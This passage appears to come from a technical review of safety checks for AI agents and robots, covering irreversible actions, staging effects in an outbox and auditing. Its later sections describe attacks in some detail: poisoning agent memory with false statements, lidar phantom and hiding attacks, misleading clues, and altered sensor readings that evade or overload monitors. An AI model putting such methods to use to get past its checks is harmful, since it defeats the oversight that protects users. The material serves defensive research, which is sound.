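Adding a good recovery policy to the refusing guardrail hardly helped. That guardrail had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash at the next step, so it often triggered too late for recovery. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, so it tended to step in while its own recovery could still work. A designer who adds a fallback to an existing check should therefore test whether the check triggers early enough for that fallback to work.

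ReGuard also advised a simulated human driver, who steered alone until the guardrail predicted danger. With its advice, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre in this test, so it measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver. In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a basket under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training.

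ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It detected only 56% of the proposed actions that would have left the car in a state it could not recover from. Training it requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, and many office tasks have no such simulator. It also relies on a single best estimate of the state, so its recovery action may be safe in that state but harmful in another that the observations still allow.

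## Reserving the strict check for actions that cannot be undone

Probes, questions and fallbacks all take time. An agent can save some of it by applying the strict check only where a mistake would be permanent and acting on its best guess everywhere else.

Suppose a robot needs a spare part, and its inventory lists the part on a certain shelf. Reading the label takes 6 seconds, but taking the wrong part without reading it loses 60. If the inventory is wrong with probability q, guessing loses 60q seconds on average, so it saves time over checking when q is below 10%. A failed guess is still useful because it shows that the inventory is wrong.

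Now suppose a mistake would instead destroy a connector and set the work back ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. Guessing then loses less time on average than checking only if q is below 1 in 6,000. If the inventory is wrong 5% of the time, a guess loses an average of 3 seconds in the first case and 1,800 in the second. When q is unknown or nobody can estimate the loss, the agent should check before a permanent step.

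### A repair at a lunar outpost

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* applies this split to a simulated rover that maintains an outpost near the Moon's south pole. A language model proposes steps, and a separate program, the executor, allows or blocks each one.

In the main example, a power unit has switched itself off. Resetting it doesn't help, because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it is defective. The only good modules are in neighbouring units that are still running. Pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the mission rules require approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

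The rover tries the reset at once, since a failed reset wastes only seconds. It then asks Earth for approval to take the good module and removes the failed one while it waits. It takes the good module only after approval arrives, then installs it and restores power. In a test where Earth refused, a version of the software that acted on assumptions had already removed the good module before the refusal arrived. Under conventional procedures, the rover reset the unit three times and then waited for new instructions.

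An action a counts as irreversible if, for every state s in which its preconditions hold and every different state s′ it can lead to,

s ∉ Reach(s′),

where Reach(s′) is the set of states the robot can get to from s′ with reversible actions that work as intended. The definition depends on what the robot can do, since an astronaut could replace the connector. Only two of the rover's operations qualify: removing a module from a running unit, and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks in place.

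Because the definition says "for every," it misses actions that are permanent only in some states. A robot that can only push can undo moving a crate across an open floor, but not moving it into a corner, so pushing does not count as irreversible even though one push may be permanent. The rover avoids this problem because its software treats removing a module from a running unit and from a dead one as different actions, and reads the unit's power state before every action. A designer without such a reading should call an action reversible only if the agent can undo it in every possible world.

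The executor also takes the surveyed positions of the equipment and the routes between them as given, but not the inventory records. The language model may use the inventory to make guesses, but only measurements can change the executor's own list of facts, which marks each fact as true, false or undecided.

After each action, the executor marks every intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified. It uses sensor readings and ignores the controller's signal that it has finished. For a grasp, it checks how far the gripper closed, whether the gripper rose by at least 5 cm, and how the camera image moved. If the rover has just put something down on a shelf that is out of the camera's view, the effect is unverified, and the fact becomes undecided even if it was known before.

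Two rules then decide what may go ahead:

- A reversible action may go ahead unless one of its preconditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may go ahead only if all its preconditions are known to be true.

The rover applies the strict check to irreversible actions. It can take a reversible action based on a guess, but only once. If the attempt fails, it must measure before relying on the same guess again.

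### Buying the cheapest measurements

When the language model proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the executor looks for the cheapest measurements that would settle them. Equipment readings are free, and reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. Identifying an item already in the gripper takes 153.6 seconds, because the rover has to put it down, read its plate and pick it up again. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If U is the set of undecided preconditions, the executor chooses measurements σ₁, …, σₖ to

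minimise c(σ₁) + … + c(σₖ),

where c is the time each one takes. Together they must reveal every fact in U, and each must start before its deadline. Approval from Earth is one of these facts, and only a request can reveal it.

The order of the approval request and the plate reading can matter. Suppose Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, so a request must start by 616.5 seconds for the reply to arrive in time. At 612 seconds, the rover needs both an approval and a plate reading. If it reads the plate first, it finishes at 617.7 seconds, too late to ask for approval. It must therefore send the request first, although the total is 314.2 seconds in either order.

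If no set of measurements can meet the deadlines, the rover stops and names the blocked action. The researchers prove that, when Earth's approval is the only fact with a deadline, no policy relying only on verified facts could carry out that action later in the mission. The proof does not show that stopping was unavoidable from the start. In one of three runs with an early Earth-set, the language model did not propose requesting approval until 723.5 seconds, and the rover had to stop. In the other two, the model proposed the request in time and the rover finished the repair.

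### What the split saved

The researchers compared the split with a rule that checks every action and a rule that acts on any assumption not known to be false. They first ran simplified simulations with a search program in place of the language model. In 21,000 trials with correct observations, the split led to no hazardous actions, meaning irreversible actions with a false precondition. This held even when every inventory entry was wrong, or when the researchers corrupted every plan that contained an irreversible step. The rule that checks every action also led to no hazardous actions, while the rule that acts on assumptions led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials.

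The zero follows from a proof, so these trials mainly show that the program carries out the rule correctly. The failures of the rule that acts on assumptions are more informative. The researchers replayed 2,033 trials in which that rule had done harm. In 69% of them, the robot had no evidence about the false precondition, and in 30% its evidence was inconclusive. A wrong inventory entry caused the harm in only 12 trials.

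They then ran a more detailed physics simulation with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner. They tested each rule in 27 runs, three on each of nine missions. The time ratio in the table compares a run's time with that of the fastest successful run on the same mission under any of the three rules.

| | Check irreversible actions only | Check every action | Act on assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
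| Successful runs | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median time ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Sets of measurements before irreversible actions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Sets of measurements before reversible actions | 0 | 21 | 0 |

The 21 extra sets of measurements took only 69 seconds across all 27 runs. Most of the delay came from the extra physical actions. For example, the rover needs an empty gripper to read a plate. In one delivery, it had already picked up the cargo when it needed a 5.7-second reading. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about 490 seconds. A fair comparison between guessing and checking has to include the time spent on such preparations.

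Checking every action could also leave the robot stuck. To read a plate, it had to empty its gripper, which required a shelf it knew was free. If it knew of none, the strict check blocked the action that would have let it find out. In 319 of the simplified trials, the robot that checked every action ran out of attempts while unsure what its gripper held. The researchers searched exhaustively for a way out of 30 such states and found none for 29 of them. With the split, the robot could try a shelf that might be occupied.

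The check sometimes helped the robot finish. In one mission, a container already stood where the cargo had to go. Under the rule that allows acting on assumptions, the cargo was handed over anyway in six of nine runs, and each time it ended up on the ground, where the rover could not retrieve it. Two of the nine runs succeeded, compared with five of seven under the split. These counts include runs in which the researchers inserted a premature handover into the plan, but the language model also proposed unverified irreversible actions 19 times on its own.

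The mission clock stopped while the language model was computing. Calls to the model took a median of 744 seconds per run under the split, 1,080 when the rover checked everything and 681 when it acted on assumptions. A real mission might therefore take much longer than the table suggests.

Conventional procedures were faster on the deliveries they were written for, taking about 465 seconds compared with 1,201 for the split with a language model. But they completed none of the seven missions with unforeseen faults, while the split succeeded in 20 of 21 runs. After engineers revised the two conventional systems, one completed four of the six fault missions it retried, and the other completed all six.

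### Wrong measurements and dropped parts

The guarantee requires correct measurements, so the researchers also ran trials in which some were wrong. No hazardous actions occurred in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. At 5%, two of 1,000 trials had a hazardous action, and at 10%, four did. Hazardous actions were rare because an error does harm only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action.

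In the detailed simulation, 0.7% of readings were wrong overall, but the rate varied by sensor. Of 64 readings of whether the gripper held anything, 3 were wrong. The trials also treated errors as independent. If a shadow makes the camera misread the same plate every time, a second reading will not correct the first.

Dropped items caused more trouble than wrong readings. The rover dropped something in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or put down an item, and five of the 58 runs under the split ended with an item lying where the rover could not reach it. Picking things up counts as reversible because the definition assumes that actions work as intended. To cover accidents, the definition would have to include every way an action can fail.

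### When guessing pays

How often guessing helps depends on how good the guesses are. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested this with language models in two text environments. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In a version of the household game ALFWorld, the agent must find an object in one of five rooms and move it to a given place.

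Cautious agents planned only as far as they had observed, then looked again. Guessing agents filled in the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. Some of the guessing agents also received accurate statistics for Coin Collector, for example that room 3 lies west of room 8 in 83% of the maps. The table shows the average number of failed attempts and model calls per problem for agents that wrote their own plans.

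| Model | Cautious | Guessing without statistics | Guessing with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failures, 4.23 calls | 3.10 failures, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failures, 2.47 calls |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 failures, 4.43 calls | 2.69 failures, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failures, 2.51 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 failures, 4.45 calls | 2.61 failures, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failures, 2.62 calls |

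With statistics, guessing saved just under two calls per problem and added about one and a half failures. Guessing was therefore worthwhile if the harm from a failure was equivalent to less than roughly 1.1 to 1.4 calls, not counting the call needed to plan again. Without statistics, guessing saved less than one call and added about three failures, so that harm had to be equivalent to less than a third of a call. On ALFWorld, where the models could rely on common sense, the figures were similar to those with statistics.

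Caution did not always reduce failures. Huang and colleagues also tested agents that write a formal description of the problem for a separate planning program to solve. On ALFWorld, the cautious version of this agent averaged more failures than the guessing version (11.6 versus 10.7 with DeepSeek-Flash, and 5.3 versus 3.1 with Qwen3.8-27B) and needed two to three times as many calls.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the formal descriptions were hard to write for this game. Their analysis of Coin Collector shows how a wrong description can make a cautious agent fail. Almost all the failures of the cautious DeepSeek-Flash agent in that game occurred because its description still gave the agent's old location, and refusing to guess about unseen rooms doesn't help an agent that is wrong about which room it is in.

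The models treated likely connections almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes added a likely connection back to its description after observing that it did not exist. Nobody tested wrong statistics, which would presumably have made guessing worse.

A failed action in these games changes nothing, so the experiment measures wasted attempts rather than harm. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing when a mistake is easy to undo, as on a familiar website, and being cautious when it is not, as in a laboratory procedure. They have not tested this advice in either setting.

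### Requiring a way back

Reversible actions can add up to a permanent result. A robot with enough battery for ten moves can undo any single move, but after six moves away from its base it cannot get home. If the state includes the battery's charge, no move is reversible unless there is a charger. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the state must return to their earlier values for a move to count as reversible.

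One solution is to ask whether the agent can still get home instead of whether it can undo each step. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, require a return policy π that satisfies

Pr(the agent reaches home by following π from wherever it is when recalled) ≥ θ.

Here the acceptance threshold θ applies to the probability that the agent returns from the whole outing. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the terrain. The agent doesn't have to retrace its steps, so the rule can permit a move that the agent could not directly undo.

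As on the tidal flat, the same policy has to work whichever world is true. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely maps, where the way back from a certain place runs through a different junction on each. Going there is unsafe because no single return policy works on both maps, even though each map has a way back.

They also reject lists of safe states and actions, because safety can depend on how many times the agent does something. If each use of an action has a 10% chance of trapping the agent, the agent has a 90% chance of getting home after one use but less than a 50% chance after seven.

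Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. In one example, a move leaves an 80% chance of return, but the algorithm counts the 20% risk twice and so allows the move only if θ is at most 0.6.

In a test, the algorithm controlled a simulated rover exploring a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so many descents were one-way. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty of its height map in 15,000 steps.

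| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as a rover under even the strictest requirement in the table. The 70% requirement gave by far the best map, but it accepts up to a 30% chance that the rover could not return. A 100% requirement was impossible to meet because the model allows for some error in every height, so no route back is completely certain.

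The rover that planned with the average of the possible terrains did as badly as the unrestricted one, even with a 98% requirement, because the average can contain a passable route where none of the possible terrains has a reliable one.

### Which software actions can an agent undo?

A software agent rarely has a map of possible states that it can search for a way to undo an action, so its designers usually label each tool by how reversible its effects are. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes and apply them to 536 tools.

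| Class | Meaning | What the agent may do | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then report it | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
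| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

An action is restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message that someone has already read fails the third condition, even if the system has a backup.

The classes are hard to apply. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of the labels with help from an AI system. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more severe and 6 were less severe. He often approved suggested ratings in batches, so the review shows that the labels are debatable but not which ones are right. Many of the differences were about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

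If a designer labels an irreversible action as reversible, the agent skips the strict check on an action it cannot undo. The opposite error is less serious, because the agent only wastes a measurement or a question. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any unknown tool as irreversible.

Their experiments also show that undoing an action can do harm. An agent edited a file, someone else changed another paragraph, and the agent then restored its saved copy, which erased the other person's work in every trial. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, and it left the file alone when both had changed the same line. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. Restoring the copy and deleting the table both returned the system exactly to its earlier state, so a test that checked only for that would have passed.

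A tool's name may not be enough to tell whether its action can be undone. When the agent closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

Actions that only read can also contribute to a leak. If an agent reads a private file and then opens a web address that contains part of the file's text, the website's owner receives that text. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any tool that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list.

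They applied this rule to records of 2,158 earlier agent runs. In 29 of them, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a rule limited to actions that write or send would have covered 18. The first rule covered the other 11 only because it counts opening a web page as a possible leak.

The new rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, but both rules triggered about 1.6 requests per run. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have needed no approval. With this many requests, people may start approving them by habit.

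### Holding effects back until the end

Instead of classifying an irreversible action and asking about it, a system can delay it. An email is easy to cancel while it is still in the outbox. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply this idea to whole tasks:

1. The agent works on a copy of its files, and its messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox.
2. The system records which results the agent used to produce each change and message.
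3. At the end, it checks all the changes and messages together.
4. If they pass, it saves the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking an agent's steps together can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating a breakdown reads log files that contain a secret access key, summarises them and writes to the team's chat channel. Each step is part of the job, but the message may reveal the key. The system has recorded that the message came from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

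In 45 workflows designed to contain such risks, an agent without protection broke the rules every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. The test shows that the method handles the kinds of problem it was designed for, but it doesn't measure how often the method would miss others.

Staging slows the agent down. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that its system, which can undo a coding agent's file changes, added 14.5% to the running time, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. Actions on outside services are harder to undo. If the agent has rented a cloud computer, restoring the agent's files does not end the rental, so the system must also send a command to shut the computer down.

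Retrying can cause harm too. If the connection fails after an agent requests a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and if it tries again it may pay twice. *UndoBench* (2026) therefore separates sending a request from the lasting change the request makes. Worlds where the payment went through and worlds where it didn't are both still possible, so the agent should look up the payment before repeating it.

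An outbox also works only for actions whose results the agent doesn't need yet. If the agent needs the reply to its first email to write the second, it must send the first before the system can check the whole task.

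## How an approved action can still do harm, and how to audit the check

Holding messages in an outbox helps a system catch a harmful one only if the check can recognise the harm. The safety proof assumes that W, the set of possible worlds, contains the true world and that the safety map is right about that world. Both assumptions must still hold when the action takes effect, and the proof covers only one action at a time. An approved action can therefore do harm in five ways, which the following two examples illustrate.

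A software agent needs to free disk space. Before deleting last week's database backup, it reads a status page that lists yesterday's backup as complete. In every world that remains possible, yesterday's backup can replace the old one, so the check allows the deletion.

A car wants to move into the middle lane of a motorway. The nearest vehicle there is 25 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. If its driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the vehicle gets 10 m closer before braking and another 10 m closer while braking. The move needs a gap of 20 m and the car has 25 m, so the check allows it.

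| Cause of harm | Deleting the backup | Changing lanes | Symptom in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true world is missing from the set | Yesterday's backup needs a key that the company has lost, and nobody listed that possibility | The driver behind takes 2 s to react, but the model allows for at most 1 s, so the car needs 30 m | The true state matches no world that was ever in the set |
| The safety map is wrong | The map ignores a law that requires the company to keep the old backup | The map ignores the wet road, where the driver can brake at only 2.5 m/s², so the car needs 30 m | The true world is in the set, and the map wrongly marks the action as safe there |
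| An observation is false or out of date | Yesterday's backup failed, but the status page lists it as complete | The vehicle is 15 m behind, not 25 m | The true world was in the set until an observation removed it |
| The world changes between check and action | Another program deletes yesterday's backup after the check | The car starts to move 0.6 s late, when the gap is down to 19 m | The check was right when it ran, but a fresh check would have blocked the action |
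| Several approved actions do harm together | A second agent deletes yesterday's backup because the old one still exists | A car from the far lane moves into the same gap | Each check was right about its own action |

To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs a log of every world the agent considered, when and why it removed any of them, what the safety map allowed, and when the action took effect. If the log omits the removed worlds, the investigator can't tell whether a false observation ruled out the actual world or nobody proposed it.

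If the check omits a possible world or uses a wrong safety map, there may be no warning before the harm occurs. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for robots that use a learned model to check their actions. If the model is confident but wrong, an unsafe action appears certified as safe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out that agents proven safe on their own can still behave unsafely in a group. In the backup example, each agent should reserve the copy it relies on before deleting the other. The first agent's reservation would then block the second agent's deletion.

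### The gap between check and action

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated office tasks that require a language-model agent to use at least two tools in sequence. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that somebody could have changed in the meantime.

Combining pairs of tools so that the second ran immediately after the first, without the model reasoning in between, shortened the average gap between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Together with two other measures, this reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. One of those measures, a detector that judged pairs of tools by their descriptions, found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans, so a designer cannot rely on it.

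An approved action can still do harm if conditions change before the agent carries it out. A 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on this problem. One showed that the problem is common in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

Software can sometimes close the gap between check and action by making the condition part of the action. The agent could ask the storage system to delete the old backup only if yesterday's backup still exists and has the version number that the agent checked. If the system checks and deletes in a single step, nothing can change in between. A car can't do this, so its check must cover everything that could happen before it moves. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it needs a gap of 26 m instead of 20 m.

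### Attacks that remove worlds

An attacker who can influence what the agent observes can get a harmful action approved by planting false evidence that rules out the true world. The attacker can also block useful work by adding enough doubt that the agent can't rule out a world in which the action would be unsafe.

For road vehicles, an attack can hide a real obstacle or create a phantom one. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of attack in 195 recorded drives and tested nine programs that detect vehicles in lidar data. The table shows five of these programs, with one setting for each attack.

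| Detector | Score on normal data | Hidden vehicles missed | Phantom vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 77% | 32% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 69.1 | 59% | 45% |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 71% | 37% |
| MSF-8f | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

These figures count only moments when the simulated hiding attack took effect. They also count a hidden vehicle as missed if the detector located it only roughly. Zhang and colleagues based the strength of the hiding attack on earlier hardware tests but did not test the detectors against real equipment. *SoK* (2025) traces how a hidden object can lead to a missed detection, a planning error and finally a collision when the car relies mainly on lidar.

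False memories can have a similar effect in a language-model agent. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a memory system that the author's company develops. False statements containing no instructions made up 1.2% of the memory, yet the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test let all 360 false statements through, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one.

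*MemPoison* (2026) reports a similar weakness in ten agents. They completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but corrupted memories shifted their responses towards what the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases. False memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those that came from users.

A false memory has little effect on unrelated tasks. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of closely related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

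These experiments did not test a worst-case check. A check that accepted memories as facts would be just as vulnerable to false ones, because it would use them to rule out worlds, possibly including the true one. If it treated each memory as a claim that might be wrong, the true world could stay in the set of possible worlds until the agent verified the claim.

### Attacks that add doubt

A phantom vehicle can make a car brake unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a wall of 1,000 false lidar points triggered emergency braking. Because sudden braking can be dangerous, an attack can do harm just by triggering the fallback.

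False clues can also waste a software agent's time. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added misleading evidence, such as fake results and dead-end links, to security puzzles without changing the correct solution. Agents that still solved a puzzle typically took 20 more turns, and some agents failed puzzles they had solved without the false clues. An agent with a fixed number of probes could use them all on such clues and have to fall back.

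*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies both openings in a single system. An agent estimates from sensor readings how many more cycles an engine can run, then schedules maintenance. Altered readings can make a failing engine look healthy or a healthy one look close to failure. Because an engine's remaining life cannot rise, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle run, ConfGuard hands the decision to a person if a new estimate does not fit the earlier ones.

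When a monitor only tested whether the estimate was within a fixed range, an attacker could cause an unnecessary repair without detection at 52.9% of the readings from healthy engines, and could hide the problem at 15.1% of the readings from failing ones. The ConfGuard monitor reduced these figures to 4.6% and zero, while referring 2.7% of normal readings to a person.

An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent could make ConfGuard refer 96.1% of decisions to people, up from 8% in the comparable test without an attack. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each referral takes half an hour, so at 100 decisions a day, the workload would rise from 4 hours a day to 48. The agent would make no harmful decision, but the maintenance staff could not keep up.

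### Why more distrust is not always safer

An agent that distrusts more of its observations is less likely to rule out the true world because of false evidence. But it also needs more genuine evidence to rule out an alarming world, which makes the agent easier to stop.

The lidar results also show a trade-off, with detectors that missed fewer hidden vehicles generally accepting more phantoms. Zhang and colleagues then gave one detector a memory of where objects had recently been. In one setting, this reduced the share of hidden vehicles it missed from 87% to 82%. But it accepted more phantoms in most settings, with the share rising from 24% to 30% in one of them.

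Part of this trade-off may come from how developers train the detectors. They often paste recorded vehicles into other scenes to get more examples, which may teach a detector to accept objects that do not fit their surroundings. A detector trained differently might therefore produce fewer phantoms without missing more real vehicles.

Karunanidhi found a sharper trade-off in an agent memory system that ranks stored statements by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of the channel they came through. With the default weights, the difference in trust could outweigh a difference in similarity of at most 0.15 × 0.7/0.6 = 0.175. The false statements were 0.32 more similar to the questions than the true ones, so the defence had almost no effect. The agent answered 31.7% of questions correctly with the defence and 30% without it.

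Giving trust a higher weight raised this limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. Karunanidhi also tested the same weight with no false statements, but with the true answers arriving through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the agent never retrieved the statements it needed. It usually said it did not know, which is safer than a wrong answer but leaves the agent almost useless.

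Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, but tested only two. Karunanidhi also suggests limiting how much retrieved material may come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this.

### What independent sources can do

More sources can ease the dilemma if an attacker controls only a few of them. Suppose n sensors can each observe the same fact, an attacker controls c of them, and the rest are always right. The agent removes a world when at least k sensors contradict it.

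Suppose c of n sensors are under attack, and the check removes a world when at least k sensors contradict it. The attacker cannot remove the true world if c < k, and cannot keep a false world in the set if n − c ≥ k. Some value of k satisfies both conditions only if n ≥ 2c + 1. With two sensors and one under attack, the designer has to choose which of these attacks to prevent. With three sensors and one under attack, setting k = 2 prevents both.

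The sensors must be able to detect the relevant fact. A camera in fog, for example, can't show that a phantom vehicle isn't there. It must also be hard to fool the sensors at the same time. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false cars or pedestrians into the camera images and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes. The detection system accepted 85.5% of them. The researchers edited the data directly and assumed that an attacker could produce the camera and lidar effects at once, so attacks on a real car might succeed less often.

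Disagreement between sensors does not always show which one is wrong. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) notes that many defences treat a lidar object without a visual counterpart as suspicious because they assume such conflicts are rare. A mirror can cause this conflict by reflecting the laser. A car that ignores lidar objects the camera cannot confirm may also ignore a real obstacle in the dark.

Earlier observations can act as another source, but an attacker may have influenced those too. When an attacker altered ConfGuard's readings gradually, each accepted reading shifted the standard for the next. The attacker could then cause unnecessary repairs at 63.8% of the readings from healthy engines. Updating the standard only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, because the standard went out of date between inspections.

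### What records of origin can do

A record of where each observation came from lets the agent recognise that five reports copied from one log count as one source. It also lets an investigator find every decision that relied on a source that turned out to be false. But the record cannot show whether a source is accurate.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks the origin of each value. Without it, altered sensor readings led to a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. The monitor did not change this rate, because the readings had arrived through the normal channel. ConfGuard's own monitors reduced it to 12%. The origin monitor stopped every attempt to insert a wrong part number, technician or time slot into a work order, while ConfGuard let 16% of these through because it checks only how urgent the work is. The two methods therefore work best together.

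Records of origin can also lose information when an agent summarises what it reads. If the agent stores a summary of an untrusted web page as its own note, any false claim on the page may gain a trusted label. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that the original source must therefore stay attached to the claim from the moment the system first stores it.

### Measuring how often the true world is missing

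An audit should first estimate m, the missing-world probability. The auditors choose logged cases at random, establish the true state without using the agent's own conclusions, and count how often that state was missing from the agent's set of possible worlds. They could try to restore each copy in the backup example, and compare the car's set with recordings from roadside cameras.

If the true rate is m, the probability of finding no miss in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below m, the auditors need this probability to be at most 5%, so

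n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m),

which is roughly 3/m when m is small. A claim of "below 1%" therefore needs 299 cases without a miss. The next table also shows how many cases they need if they allow one or two misses.

| Claimed missing-world rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 | about 6,300 |

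The auditors must decide on the sample size and the number of permitted misses beforehand. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A good system can also fail an audit that uses a small sample. If the system's true miss rate is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance of at least one miss in 299 cases.

The cases must be independent, so 300 checks of the same backup do not count as 300 cases. In ConfGuard, for example, neighbouring readings share 29 of 30 cycles of data. When the researchers set the limits for one version by treating each reading as independent, it referred 14.0% of normal readings to people, although the target was 5%. When they used whole engine histories instead, it referred 3.4%.

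Results on ordinary cases also don't show how often the check would fail on cases an attacker chose. Even without an attacker, a 1% miss rate produces many misses over enough decisions, so the auditors should set the acceptable miss rate based on the number of decisions and the harm a miss could cause.

### Testing the rest of the check

The auditors should next test the agent in worlds its designers did not list. They can run each task twice in a closed test environment, once unchanged and once with an unlisted condition added, as Golinelli and colleagues did with their puzzles. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the added condition from the difficulty of the task. Some tests should include false evidence that a harmful action is safe, and others should include false alarms about a harmless action.

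In the SafeCommit experiment, the agent never fell back when the true world was missing from its candidates. Auditors should therefore include in some planted cases a reading that fits none of the candidates, to test whether the agent stops. If no available observation reveals the planted world, the auditors should count the case as a miss and ask the designers to add that world to the candidates.

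People who did not build the agent should review the safety map. They should judge which actions are safe in each described world before seeing which ones the map allows, because otherwise they may just approve the existing entries. The cases they review should include many irreversible actions that the map marks as safe, since an error there does the most harm.

Auditors should test the fallback under difficult conditions. They can trigger it halfway through a transfer, when the person on call does not answer, or when many agents ask for help at once. For a car, they should use a closed track or a simulator to test whether it can leave a busy lane safely.

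Finally, they should sort every stuck episode by cause:

- The action was unsafe in the true world, so the check was right to block it.
- An available probe could have ruled out the danger, but the agent did not use it.
- The stored set was larger than necessary, or the safety map was too strict.
- False or outdated evidence kept an alarming world in the set.
- No available observation could have settled the question.

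The last cause calls for a new sensor or a different task. Lowering the safety standard would only hide the problem. A sudden rise in stuck episodes may also signal an attack. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest comparing the rate across all machines with the normal rate, but they have not tested this.

| Test | Result that should fail the audit |
|---|---|
| Missing-world rate | More misses than the auditors allowed beforehand |
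| Planted worlds | The agent observes something that fits no candidate but still acts |
| Safety map | The reviewers find that an action marked as safe could cause permanent harm |
| Gap between check and action | The auditors make the action unsafe after the check, and the agent still carries it out |
| Combined actions | Actions that pass separately do harm together |
| Fallback | The fallback causes harm, or nobody responds before the deadline |
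| Stuck episodes | The check blocks safe work more often than the agreed limit, or the log does not reveal why |

If a test fails, the agent should need human approval for the affected actions until the designers have fixed the problem. The next audit needs new cases, since a system may pass the old ones only because its designers have seen them. The system also needs another audit when it gets a new sensor, tool or language model, because the earlier cases may no longer resemble what the agent will face.
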